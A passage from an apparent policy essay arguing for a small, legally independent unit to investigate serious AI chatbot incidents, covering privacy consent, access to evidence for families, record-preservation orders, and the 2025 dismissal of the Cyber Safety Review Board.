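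The investigators' powers should also be limited to protect privacy, because a government body would be reading some of the most intimate conversations people have. It should generally need consent from the user or, if the user has died, from the family, but a judge should be able to override a refusal when other users may be in danger.

Families might object if the law kept the investigator's findings out of lawsuits, as it does with NTSB accident reports. A fair compromise would protect what engineers say to the investigator but give families the underlying transcripts, version records and test results.

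A small unit inside an existing regulator might be enough to begin with. Its most useful power would be to order an operator and its model's developer, on the day the unit hears of a serious incident, to preserve the relevant records and model version. Such an order costs very little compared with a full investigation, and it keeps the evidence available for whichever court, coroner or regulator later takes the case.

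Such a unit would also need legal protection from the government that created it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board examined major hacks but couldn't compel companies to give evidence. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.
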